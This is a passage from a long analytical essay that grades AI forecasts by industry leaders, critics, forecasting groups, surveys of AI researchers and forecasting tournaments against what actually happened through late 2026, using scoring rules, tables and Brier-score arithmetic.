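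Marcus's complaint is mostly fair, but the two claims differ slightly. The new one excludes physical work, as *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (Free Press Journal, 2026) explains, but predicts superhuman skill at everything else. Musk also allowed 20 months in 2024 and only 16 in 2026. His deadline moved back 24 months while 28 months passed, so it slipped more slowly than Good's dates had. We would expect a shrinking wait from someone tracking real progress, but two dates are very weak evidence. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that within a month Musk had loosened the deadline again, to the end of 2027 or 2028.

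Musk's longest timeline for human-level AI may turn out to be his most accurate. In 2022 he told Jack Dorsey, a founder of Twitter, that it would most likely arrive by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged him to bet on it in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, and their side looks riskier now than it did then.

Musk's dates for self-driving cars slipped much further. TechLife's *Will universal artificial intelligence be realized in 2029* reports that he said in 2015 that real autonomous vehicles were two years away. In 2019 he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road by 2020. Tesla did not start carrying paying passengers until June 2025, ten years after the first prediction, and then only in part of Austin with an employee in each car.

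Marcus suspects that Musk's predicted dates are so often too early because early dates raise Tesla's share price. Sincere overoptimism would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the dates alone which explanation is right.

### Amodei's claim about code, graded three ways

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that within three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code. The claim has a number and a deadline, but it is hard to resolve because Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to measure the share.

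In October 2025, a month after the deadline, Amodei said the figure was already true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Nobody counts all the world's code, and AI probably writes a much smaller share of the code at an ordinary bank or hospital than at Anthropic.

The share of lines written by AI also differs from the share of work it does. If AI took over 90% of a programmer's work and did it instantly, the programmer would finish 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 times as fast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites an internal survey from April 2026 in which Anthropic's staff estimated an average speed-up of about four times. It also cites a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI's abilities, which found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought these figures were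 too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that would sometimes make them work without it. So a programmer may still do much of the work even when AI writes nearly all the code. *2025 in AI predictions* therefore grades the prediction "false in the relevant sense", commenting that the number of lines is not a relevant measure.

The grade depends on the rule:

| Rule | Whose code | Latest date | Grade |
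|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Everyone's | September 2025 | Miss (0) |
| Half credit for a near miss | Everyone's | September 2025 | Partial (½) |
| Generous about date and scope | Leading AI companies' | September 2026 | Hit (1) |

The middle rule comes from the annual State of AI Report, which gives half credit when a predicted event happens but its size differs from the prediction. The generous rule allows 18 months for a six-month prediction, as Todd (2026) suggests in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. This rule also relies on Amodei's own statements about his company.

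The strict rule seems the fairest for judging Amodei's public prediction, because most listeners would have taken "the code" to mean code in general. His prediction was wrong by that rule, but someone who ignored him for that reason would have been badly unprepared for how programming changed over the next year.

### Altman's agents

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using other software.) AI Forecast Ledger grades the prediction as missed.

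That is a little harsh. General-purpose assistants that book trips or order food did struggle to find users in 2025, but programming agents did much better. By September, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $500 million, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). One could reasonably say that the first agents had joined one profession, and that most companies' output had hardly changed. Altman also wrote "may", which makes the prediction almost impossible to refute.

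Altman has sometimes been less optimistic than others in the industry. In September 2026 he said that a year earlier he had not expected a short path to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but that he now thought one was possible. Marcus found this hard to reconcile with Altman's claim in August 2025 that GPT-5 could do anything a person with a PhD could. Altman also said in 2025 that human-level AI would probably arrive during the current US president's term, which ends in January 2029.

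### How early were company leaders?

In October 2026, Todd, a commentator who had published his own forecasts in 2025, reviewed 18 months of predictions. He concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Company leaders were the main exception, and he thought they had been only slightly too optimistic. In his view, anyone who had assumed that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

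Todd's finding is compatible with the leaders' many missed deadlines. If a leader predicts that something will happen in six months and it takes eleven, a grader records a miss, but the prediction is still very useful to a planner who didn't know whether to expect it in one year or ten.

Todd's allowance works less well as a general rule. He worked it out after seeing the results, from a period when AI was improving unusually fast, and it concerns claims about the next few months. Multiplying the wait in Musk's 20-month claim of April 2024 by one to three gives a window from December 2025 to April 2029, which is too wide to help much. A factor of three would have been far too small for Musk's predictions about self-driving cars.

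Todd himself erred in the other direction, by predicting progress that was too slow. He explains that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. When a score grows by a steady percentage, it takes as long to rise from 10% to 20% as from 2% to 4%. A forecaster who expects it to gain the same number of points each time will therefore greatly underestimate its growth once it leaves the bottom of the scale. In August 2025 Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. AI systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

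### Schmidt, Marcus and mathematics

The most striking success among the optimists' predictions was in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year, and world-class programmers within one or two. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

In September 2026 an AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. By October AI had solved hundreds of other significant open problems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Marcus was therefore wrong to dismiss the whole idea. A strict judge could still fault Schmidt's prediction, because the Millennium problem was solved about fourteen months after he spoke instead of twelve, and because mathematicians do more than solve problems, such as deciding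 which questions are worth asking.

Marcus's record on deadlines is much better. He was right that no AI would be smarter than every human by the end of 2025. He also predicted that by then no single system would solve more than four of ten challenges he had discussed with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as "correct". Marcus says he warned in 2016 that rare situations would be a serious obstacle for driverless cars, and in 2001 that large neural networks would make things up. Both problems proved real and persistent.

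The ten challenges run to the end of 2027. Some require only what most people can do, such as following the plot of a new film, while others require prize-winning novels. In September 2026 Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero", which looks too low. One challenge is to turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check, and two months later Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in that form. The challenge covers arbitrary proofs, though, so a strict judge might still want more evidence. *2025 in AI predictions* had already suggested that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension challenge. Marcus has a stake in the count, so an outside judge would be better placed to make it.

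Betting against bold deadlines is also fairly easy, as Bryan Caplan's perfect record suggested. If an event has a 5% chance of happening in any year, someone who says "not this year" will be right 19 times out of 20 without special insight. Marcus earned more credit for identifying the obstacle to self-driving cars in advance than for doubting Musk's dates.

### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and human spaceflight. He has reviewed them every January since, which few other public forecasters have done with theirs, and he plans to continue until 2050.

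Brooks wrote many of his predictions in the form "no earlier than". For example, he expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. Such a prediction can fail only if the thing arrives early, so it counts as right so far as long as nothing happens. Musk instead predicts that things will happen by a certain date, so his predictions fail whenever progress is late. If robots improve slowly, Brooks will therefore seem more accurate than Musk, even if their errors are the same size.

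Brooks's scorecard still has some value, because he publicly committed to particular years and a surprise could prove him wrong at any time. A mathematician who predicted in 2018 that AI would solve no important open problem before 2040 would have been proved wrong in 2026. Brooks's approach worked very well for self-driving cars, which arrived late.

Brooks is still sceptical about humanoid robots. When Marcus asked him in 2026 about Musk's forecast of a billion of them, Brooks called the idea a "hallucination". He said that no humanoid robot then in use was close to even 1% as productive as a person. That claim doesn't address how quickly the robots might improve.

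### Zitron and the end of progress

Ed Zitron, a writer who also runs a public relations firm, has argued since 2024 that generative AI is close to its limits and that the companies behind it are in serious trouble. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu calls him the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen. In 2022, Luu had found that the futurists were nearly always wrong, so he can't easily be accused of favouring optimists.

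Luu found Zitron "wrong on roughly everything". In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Google's parent company and Microsoft grew by at least 15% in 2025 and faster in early 2026. Zitron also implied that Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, would find no buyer even at $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion.

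Zitron's claims about what AI can do fared no better than those about business. Hacker News commenter simianwords collected some of them, including a 2024 statement that Zitron saw no signs that the design behind today's models could do "significantly more" than it already did. Zitron also argued that year that models would not get better at avoiding invented facts, which would have limited their usefulness to 2024 levels. Within two years, models of the same general design were solving famous problems in mathematics. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* found that his claims that companies weren't using AI and that it wouldn't become more efficient no longer held up either.

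Zitron's confidence makes the record worse. When Google said it aimed to have 500 million users for its Gemini assistant by the end of the year, he called this "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired". Gemini reached 750 million. If we treat such language as near certainty, each failure adds almost a full point to the total from which a Brier score is averaged. Zitron would then need three equally confident successes for every failure just to match a person who answers 50% every time:

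(1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25

Luu's choice of claims matters here too. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without asking for good or bad ones, read the original posts, and excluded claims that were untestable or bound to be true. He left out a prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, because any company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other. OpenAI raised the money, so the prediction was correct, though some of Zitron's critics have wrongly listed it as a failure. Luu's reasoning is sound, but such exclusions can easily change a score. A forecaster with ten failed predictions and ten obvious truths has a hit rate of 50% if a grader counts everything and 0% if the grader leaves out the obvious truths.

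Luu also noticed that Zitron gave fewer dates for his predictions as more of them failed. Zitron wrote that putting times on things wasn't very useful. Omitting dates protects a forecaster's record but gives readers less to check. Luu thinks Zitron is the mirror image of Kurzweil because he repeatedly predicts that progress will stop.

### AI 2027 as a forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The scenario contains enough numbers to compare its pace with that of actual events.

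They express the result as a pace. At a pace r, an event that the scenario placed T months after the start takes T / r months. For example, a 12-month step takes about 13 months at a pace of 90% and about 17 months at 70%.

In February 2026 AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in its scenario. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, rose much more slowly than predicted, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at a rate of about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. AI Futures Project got the 65% figure by averaging within categories such as revenue and computing power and then across them. Averaging all 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, largely because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

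By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may have come from the authors dropping the oldest questions, including those on benchmark scores for mid-2025. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that their worst error concerned society, as the survey they had chosen to measure public attention to AI showed no increase. China had also not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario said it would do by mid-2026. Revenue was far higher than predicted. Todd notes that the scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion.

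A pace of 70–90% is very good for such a detailed scenario, which many readers in 2025 thought absurdly fast. Its title gives a misleading idea of what the authors believed. They described the course of events they thought most likely, which can come well before their median date, the date by which they thought the event more likely than not. In August 2026 they still disagreed widely about when AI would be able to replace a leading company's human programmers. Lifland and colleagues gave medians of November 2027 for Daniel Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 at the start of the year, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

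In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts again, and by much more, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, five months ahead of their scenario on that measure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress.

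The forecasters who made one of the boldest predictions of 2025 had therefore become too cautious by the summer of 2026, at least on this one measure. METR's estimate covers only one company and is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters have moved their dates later and then earlier within two years, so the latest dates are provisional too.

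Leopold Aschenbrenner's much-discussed 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and four as still open or too early to grade. It rates one as clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fade away.

### Why scorecards disagree

Depending on whose list one reads, people who predict AI are right about half the time or never:

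| Record | How the claims were chosen | Graded | Full hits | With half credit for partials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | Its own forecasts, fixed in advance | 69 | 48% | 57% |
| HN Predictions | Forum posts on all topics | 5,807 | 41% | Not given |
| AI Forecast Ledger | The "loudest" claims | 5 | 20% | 20% |
| *2025 in AI predictions* | Notable claims about 2025 | 12 | 8% | 13% |
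| Keenable | Missed deadlines only | 44 | 0% | 0% |

State of AI Report (2026) has the most informative record of these. Each year it publishes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, then grades every one a year later. So far it has counted 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. It grades its own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but it keeps the original wording and publishes a reason for each grade. Partials can matter a lot, as in the grades for 2025, which were two hits, five partials and three misses. One of those partials was a prediction that opposition to data centres would grow in the United States and affect the 2026 elections. Opposition became a campaign issue, but State of AI Report withheld full credit because the prediction had also called for an effect on the results.

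The misses on that list were mostly errors of timing. The 2023 report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. The 2024 report marked this as a miss, but it came true later. Counting partly correct predictions as half, the predictions assessed up to the 2024 report scored 75% on companies' products and behaviour, 63% on research, and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. The last two scores rest on only four predictions each, so they are weak evidence that investors and governments are harder to predict than engineers.

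Lists of widely publicised claims produce lower scores because claims usually attract attention by being surprising, and surprising things usually don't happen. *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges that the people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect the most from AI. Of its 12 graded claims, only Marcus's is marked fully correct. At the extreme, Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 failures by 30 people and, by design, no successes. It is useful for looking up a failed prediction, but it can't be used to estimate how often predictions fail.

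Small samples add to the problem, because one debatable grade can double a score. AI Forecast Ledger had settled only five forecasts by September 2026 and graded one correct, the forecast that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Applying the half-credit rule to Amodei's claim about code would raise the ledger's score from 20% to 30%, and the generous rule would raise it to 40%.

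Deadlines can also make a track record look better than it is. HN Predictions' *What Hacker News said would happen, and what actually did* (2026) sorts Hacker News forecasts by the year they come due. Among those due in 2025, 299 came true, 314 did not and 98 were partly true. Among those due in 2029, 162 have already come true and only seven have failed, but the resulting success rate of 96% is misleading, because a prediction that something will happen by 2029 can come true at any time but normally can't fail until that year is over. The other 3,876 are still pending, and many of them will fail.

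None of these percentages reflects how confident the forecaster was. In 2024 Aidan McLau, who posts about AI online, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, and *2025 in AI predictions* lists the claim as false. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027, and an AI did so in September 2026. The questions differ, but the forecasts can be compared by their squared error, which is 0.6² = 0.36 for McLau and 0.93², or about 0.86, for Todd. McLau's forecast looked like hype, but its squared error was less than half that of Todd's more cautious forecast.

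## Surveys of AI researchers compared with what happened

A survey can include researchers who would never volunteer a prediction, which reduces the selection effect that distorts collections of public statements by company leaders and commentators. But most of these researchers have no forecasting record, and many have hardly thought about the question. In the largest survey covered here, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. Researchers' answers also depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

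### The first polls

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in machine intelligence or related fields. He asked how long it would take to build computers with the intelligence of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50.

The first group had been proved wrong by 1992. The second group's prediction ran to 2022, and it was wrong too. ChatGPT came out in November of that year but fell well short of an adult's general ability. Only the third group, the largest, has not been proved wrong. These respondents deserve some credit for resisting the optimism of the time, though their answer of "more than 50 years" would be right whether the date turned out to be 2030 or 2500. Nobody seems to have asked the 67 respondents how confident they were, so we can't judge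 their calibration.

People at a 2006 conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop were even more sceptical. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes some of their answers. Of 123 people, 41% thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, asking when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of about 549 people asked, 170 replied. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040. Enthusiasts strongly influenced this figure, because 72 of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on human-level AI. The enthusiasts' median was 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050. The enthusiasts also had the highest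 response rate, at 65%, compared with 29% among the 100 most-cited AI authors and 10% in a Greek association of AI researchers.

### The larger surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has led a series of surveys designed to avoid this problem. It invited every author it could reach from leading AI conferences, and the invitations didn't mention AI's risks. In 2023 it also paid respondents roughly $50 each. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of a similar group.

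| Survey | Replies | Response rate | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 usable forecasts | 20% | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 |
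| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | Same as in 2016 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Same as in 2016 | 2047 |

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers.

Low response rates would matter most if people with unusual opinions were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the surveys, reports that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to answer in 2023. These researchers also expected human-level AI sooner than others did, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

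The dates in the table also depend on how the researchers combined the answers. In the AI Impacts surveys, each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's points, then average the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

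The method used to combine researchers' forecasts can change the result considerably. In the 2016 survey, researchers estimated when AI would be able to write a New York Times bestseller. Grace and colleagues first reported a combined forecast of 2049, but Zhang and colleagues got 2059 from the same survey by combining the individual forecasts differently. A ten-year difference between two surveys may therefore not mean that researchers changed their minds.

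### Tasks with dates

The surveys' predictions about particular tasks are easier to check than their dates for human-level AI. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 predictions for 32 tasks with what AI had achieved by 2023. The table shows eight of the tasks, with later results added for the last two.

| Task | Predicted in 2016 | Predicted in 2022 | Achieved |
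|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
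| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

(The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates, and its problems have known answers. An AI that solves open research problems can presumably match its best entrants, so "by 2026" is a cautious date. The task in the last row also requires the AI to think of the theorems itself, which a strict judge might want to see more of.)

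The 2016 respondents' predictions looked very good in 2023. Alexander counted six tasks that they had expected too early and six too late, so they had no obvious bias. He was especially impressed that they had given exactly the right year for the history essay. But that success depends on how their answers are averaged, because Grace and colleagues' own figure was 2026, three years too late.

The 2022 respondents did much worse. AI had achieved nine of the tasks by 2023, all earlier than they predicted. They expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had already done so in 2019. Some may have known this and assumed that the question meant something harder. That doesn't explain their forecasts of four to ten years for the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey.

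Alexander suspects that respondents choose a wait that sounds right for a task of that difficulty, whatever the year. If they had given the same wait in 2016 and 2022, their predicted dates would have moved six years later. The predicted date for the median task moved three years later, about halfway between what a constant wait and a constant date would produce. On this theory, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because they said "several years" about tasks that were in fact several years away. The 2022 respondents gave the same answer about tasks that were only a few months away.

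Mathematics is an exception, and the 2022 respondents' forecasts for it look better now than when Alexander graded them. They predicted a date for the Putnam 24 years earlier than the 2016 respondents had, and a date for publishable theorems 29 years earlier. Both dates were still too late, the Putnam by a year or two and the theorems by about eleven years, but the 2016 dates were too late by roughly 25 and 40 years.

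Predictions that a task would be feasible by a date when AI had still not done it are less clearly wrong than the table suggests. The surveys defined a task as *feasible* if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Perhaps nobody tried very hard to beat people at Angry Birds, so that prediction could have been right even though no program had done it. This doubt doesn't apply to the predictions that were too pessimistic, because a task that AI has already done is clearly feasible.

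Respondents were also bad at predicting which tasks AI would achieve first. For the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order. They seem to have judged difficulty partly by what people find hard, as AI's pioneers did in the 1950s. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to be able to fold laundry in less than six years but to take more than forty to do mathematical research.

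### The Millennium Prize problems

The largest error concerned famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to be able to solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, or about 2050. In the December 2024 survey, the median forecast was about 2054, according to Todd. An AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 21 months after that survey instead of about 29 years.

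The predicted date had therefore moved slightly later, even though the evidence suggested an earlier one. Between the two surveys, Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The result of September 2026 was not a fluke, since AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a later panel of experts who gave a 60% chance of success by 2040, but they also counted it as success if AI only gave substantial help.

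Todd, whose own forecast was also far too cautious, says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many of the surveyed researchers probably expected the same, which was reasonable in 2024, when AI's best-known successes in mathematics were on contest problems people had already solved.

Most respondents were not mathematicians, and researchers who work on computer vision or robot arms may know little about automated proof. But they were AI researchers from leading conferences, and the event was less than two years away, so the difficulty of seeing decades ahead can hardly explain this error.

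### Thirteen years earlier in fourteen months

In AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will be able to do every task moved from 2060 in the summer of 2022 to 2047 in October 2023. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six venues in 2023, up from two in 2022, but this doesn't explain the change, because researchers from the original two venues gave very similar answers to the rest.

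The forecast most likely changed because ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several competing chatbots had come out in the meantime, and AI's risks had become a subject of open letters and government policy. Changing a forecast in response to new evidence is sensible, but such a large change suggests that the earlier date did not rest on a firm view of how AI would develop.

Predictions for particular tasks moved much less than the prediction for human-level AI. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, respondents moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. The difference is partly arithmetic, since a task predicted to be five years away can't move thirteen years earlier. But the predicted wait for human-level AI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24, which is a large change given that respondents' expectations for most individual tasks had hardly moved.

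Forecast dates can also move later. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and matched the two sets of answers for 49 of them. Their combined date had moved back 14 years, from 2062 to 2076, in little more than three years. With so few people, this could easily be chance. The 2019 survey's other respondents are harder to compare with those of 2016 because Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes.

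### The same future, asked about differently

In the AI Impacts surveys, some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two groups' estimates should be close.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
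| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, then for any year t:

P(every occupation by t) ≥ P(every task by t)

In 2023, researchers who were asked about tasks gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the chance for every occupation by then should have been at least as high, but researchers who were asked about occupations gave a 50% chance only by 2116. No individual necessarily contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions. But the groups were chosen at random, so their answers should have been similar if researchers had settled views.

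Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job that they thought machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about specific jobs may make full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would replace people, although the question told them not to.

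The researchers most often suggested that computer and mathematical jobs would be the last to become automatable. Science jobs were the second most common suggestion. Three years later, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and solving famous problems in mathematics.

A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents estimated the chance of human-level AI within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half estimated the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023, people given fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while people given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047 averages the two forms, because nobody knows which is more accurate. The 17-year difference between the two forms is larger than the well-known shift in the published date from 2060 to 2047.

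Researchers were also asked how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, which gave a third, indirect estimate of when the area would reach that level. An area that had covered 40% of the distance in ten years would need another 15 years at the same speed to cover the remaining 60%. The median result was 19 years, compared with 24 when the question was about every task and 93 when it was about every occupation.

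Grace and colleagues accept that these effects are evidence against the accuracy of even the combined answers. Averaging can't remove an error that the question causes in everyone's answers. In the FAQ, Grace says there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". She defends them by arguing that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that many informed guesses are often better than a single unacknowledged one.

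### Did the ranges include what happened?

Respondents also gave early and late dates to express their uncertainty, so it may seem unfair to judge the surveys by their medians. If the respondents were well calibrated, AI should become able to do about one task in ten before its 10% date and about one in ten after its 90% date.

The 2016 ranges did well on this test, with only one task, Angry Birds, falling outside its range by 2023. But wide ranges are more likely to be right, and one as wide as McCarthy's "five to 500 years" would pass almost any such test.

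The 2022 ranges failed badly. Of the nine tasks that AI had achieved by 2023, eight came before their 10% dates. AI had already done three of the nine before the survey began, but even without those, at least five of the remaining six were earlier than the ranges allowed. If the tasks were independent and each had a 10% chance of arriving that early, the chance of five or more doing so would be:

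6 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9 + 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.00006

That is about one in 18,000, but the tasks weren't independent. ChatGPT accounted for five of them, so the respondents may have made one large mistake rather than five. They treated skills such as answering factual questions and writing essays as separate problems, but a single general model soon solved several of them at once.

The range is unlikely to excuse the Millennium Prize forecast either. Suppose a researcher in December 2024 thought that a solution was equally likely to come in any given year until it arrived, and had a median wait of 29 years. The chance they gave to the first 21 months, or 1.75 years, would be:

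1 − 0.5^(1.75/29) ≈ 0.04

Events with a 4% probability do sometimes happen, and a few respondents probably gave much earlier dates. But a researcher who expected to need new ideas first would have given the opening months a probability below 4%.

The ranges forecast for human-level AI have hardly been tested. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance of it by 2022, and respondents to the 2016 survey gave 10% by 2025. It had not arrived by either date, but well-calibrated 10% forecasts would fail to come true nine times out of ten. The next such date is 2027. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance that by then machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

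## Forecasting tournaments with scored probabilities

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers score each probability against the outcome and reward accuracy, whereas the researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys earned nothing extra for being right. Organisers can also compare experts on a subject with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, which were mostly about politics and economics. Most superforecasters finished in the top 2% in at least one year of the 2011–2015 tournament.

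Better incentives and better forecasters have not been enough to make predictions about AI accurate. Nearly every group has underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, and superforecasters have usually expected slower progress than experts have. Forecasts about money, public opinion and the spread of AI have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

### The persuasion tournament

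In June 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters. Most of the others were experts on threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone argued again and submitted new forecasts. People typically spent dozens of hours on this. As *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains, the organisers rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy, so participants benefited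 from writing explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly moved either side's views. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

By mid-2025 the organisers could grade 38 of the 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of these were about what AI could do. Three covered scores on the benchmarks MATH (school contest problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025. The probabilities below come from the institute's *What did forecasters get right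 and wrong*, and the Brier scores are calculated from them.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
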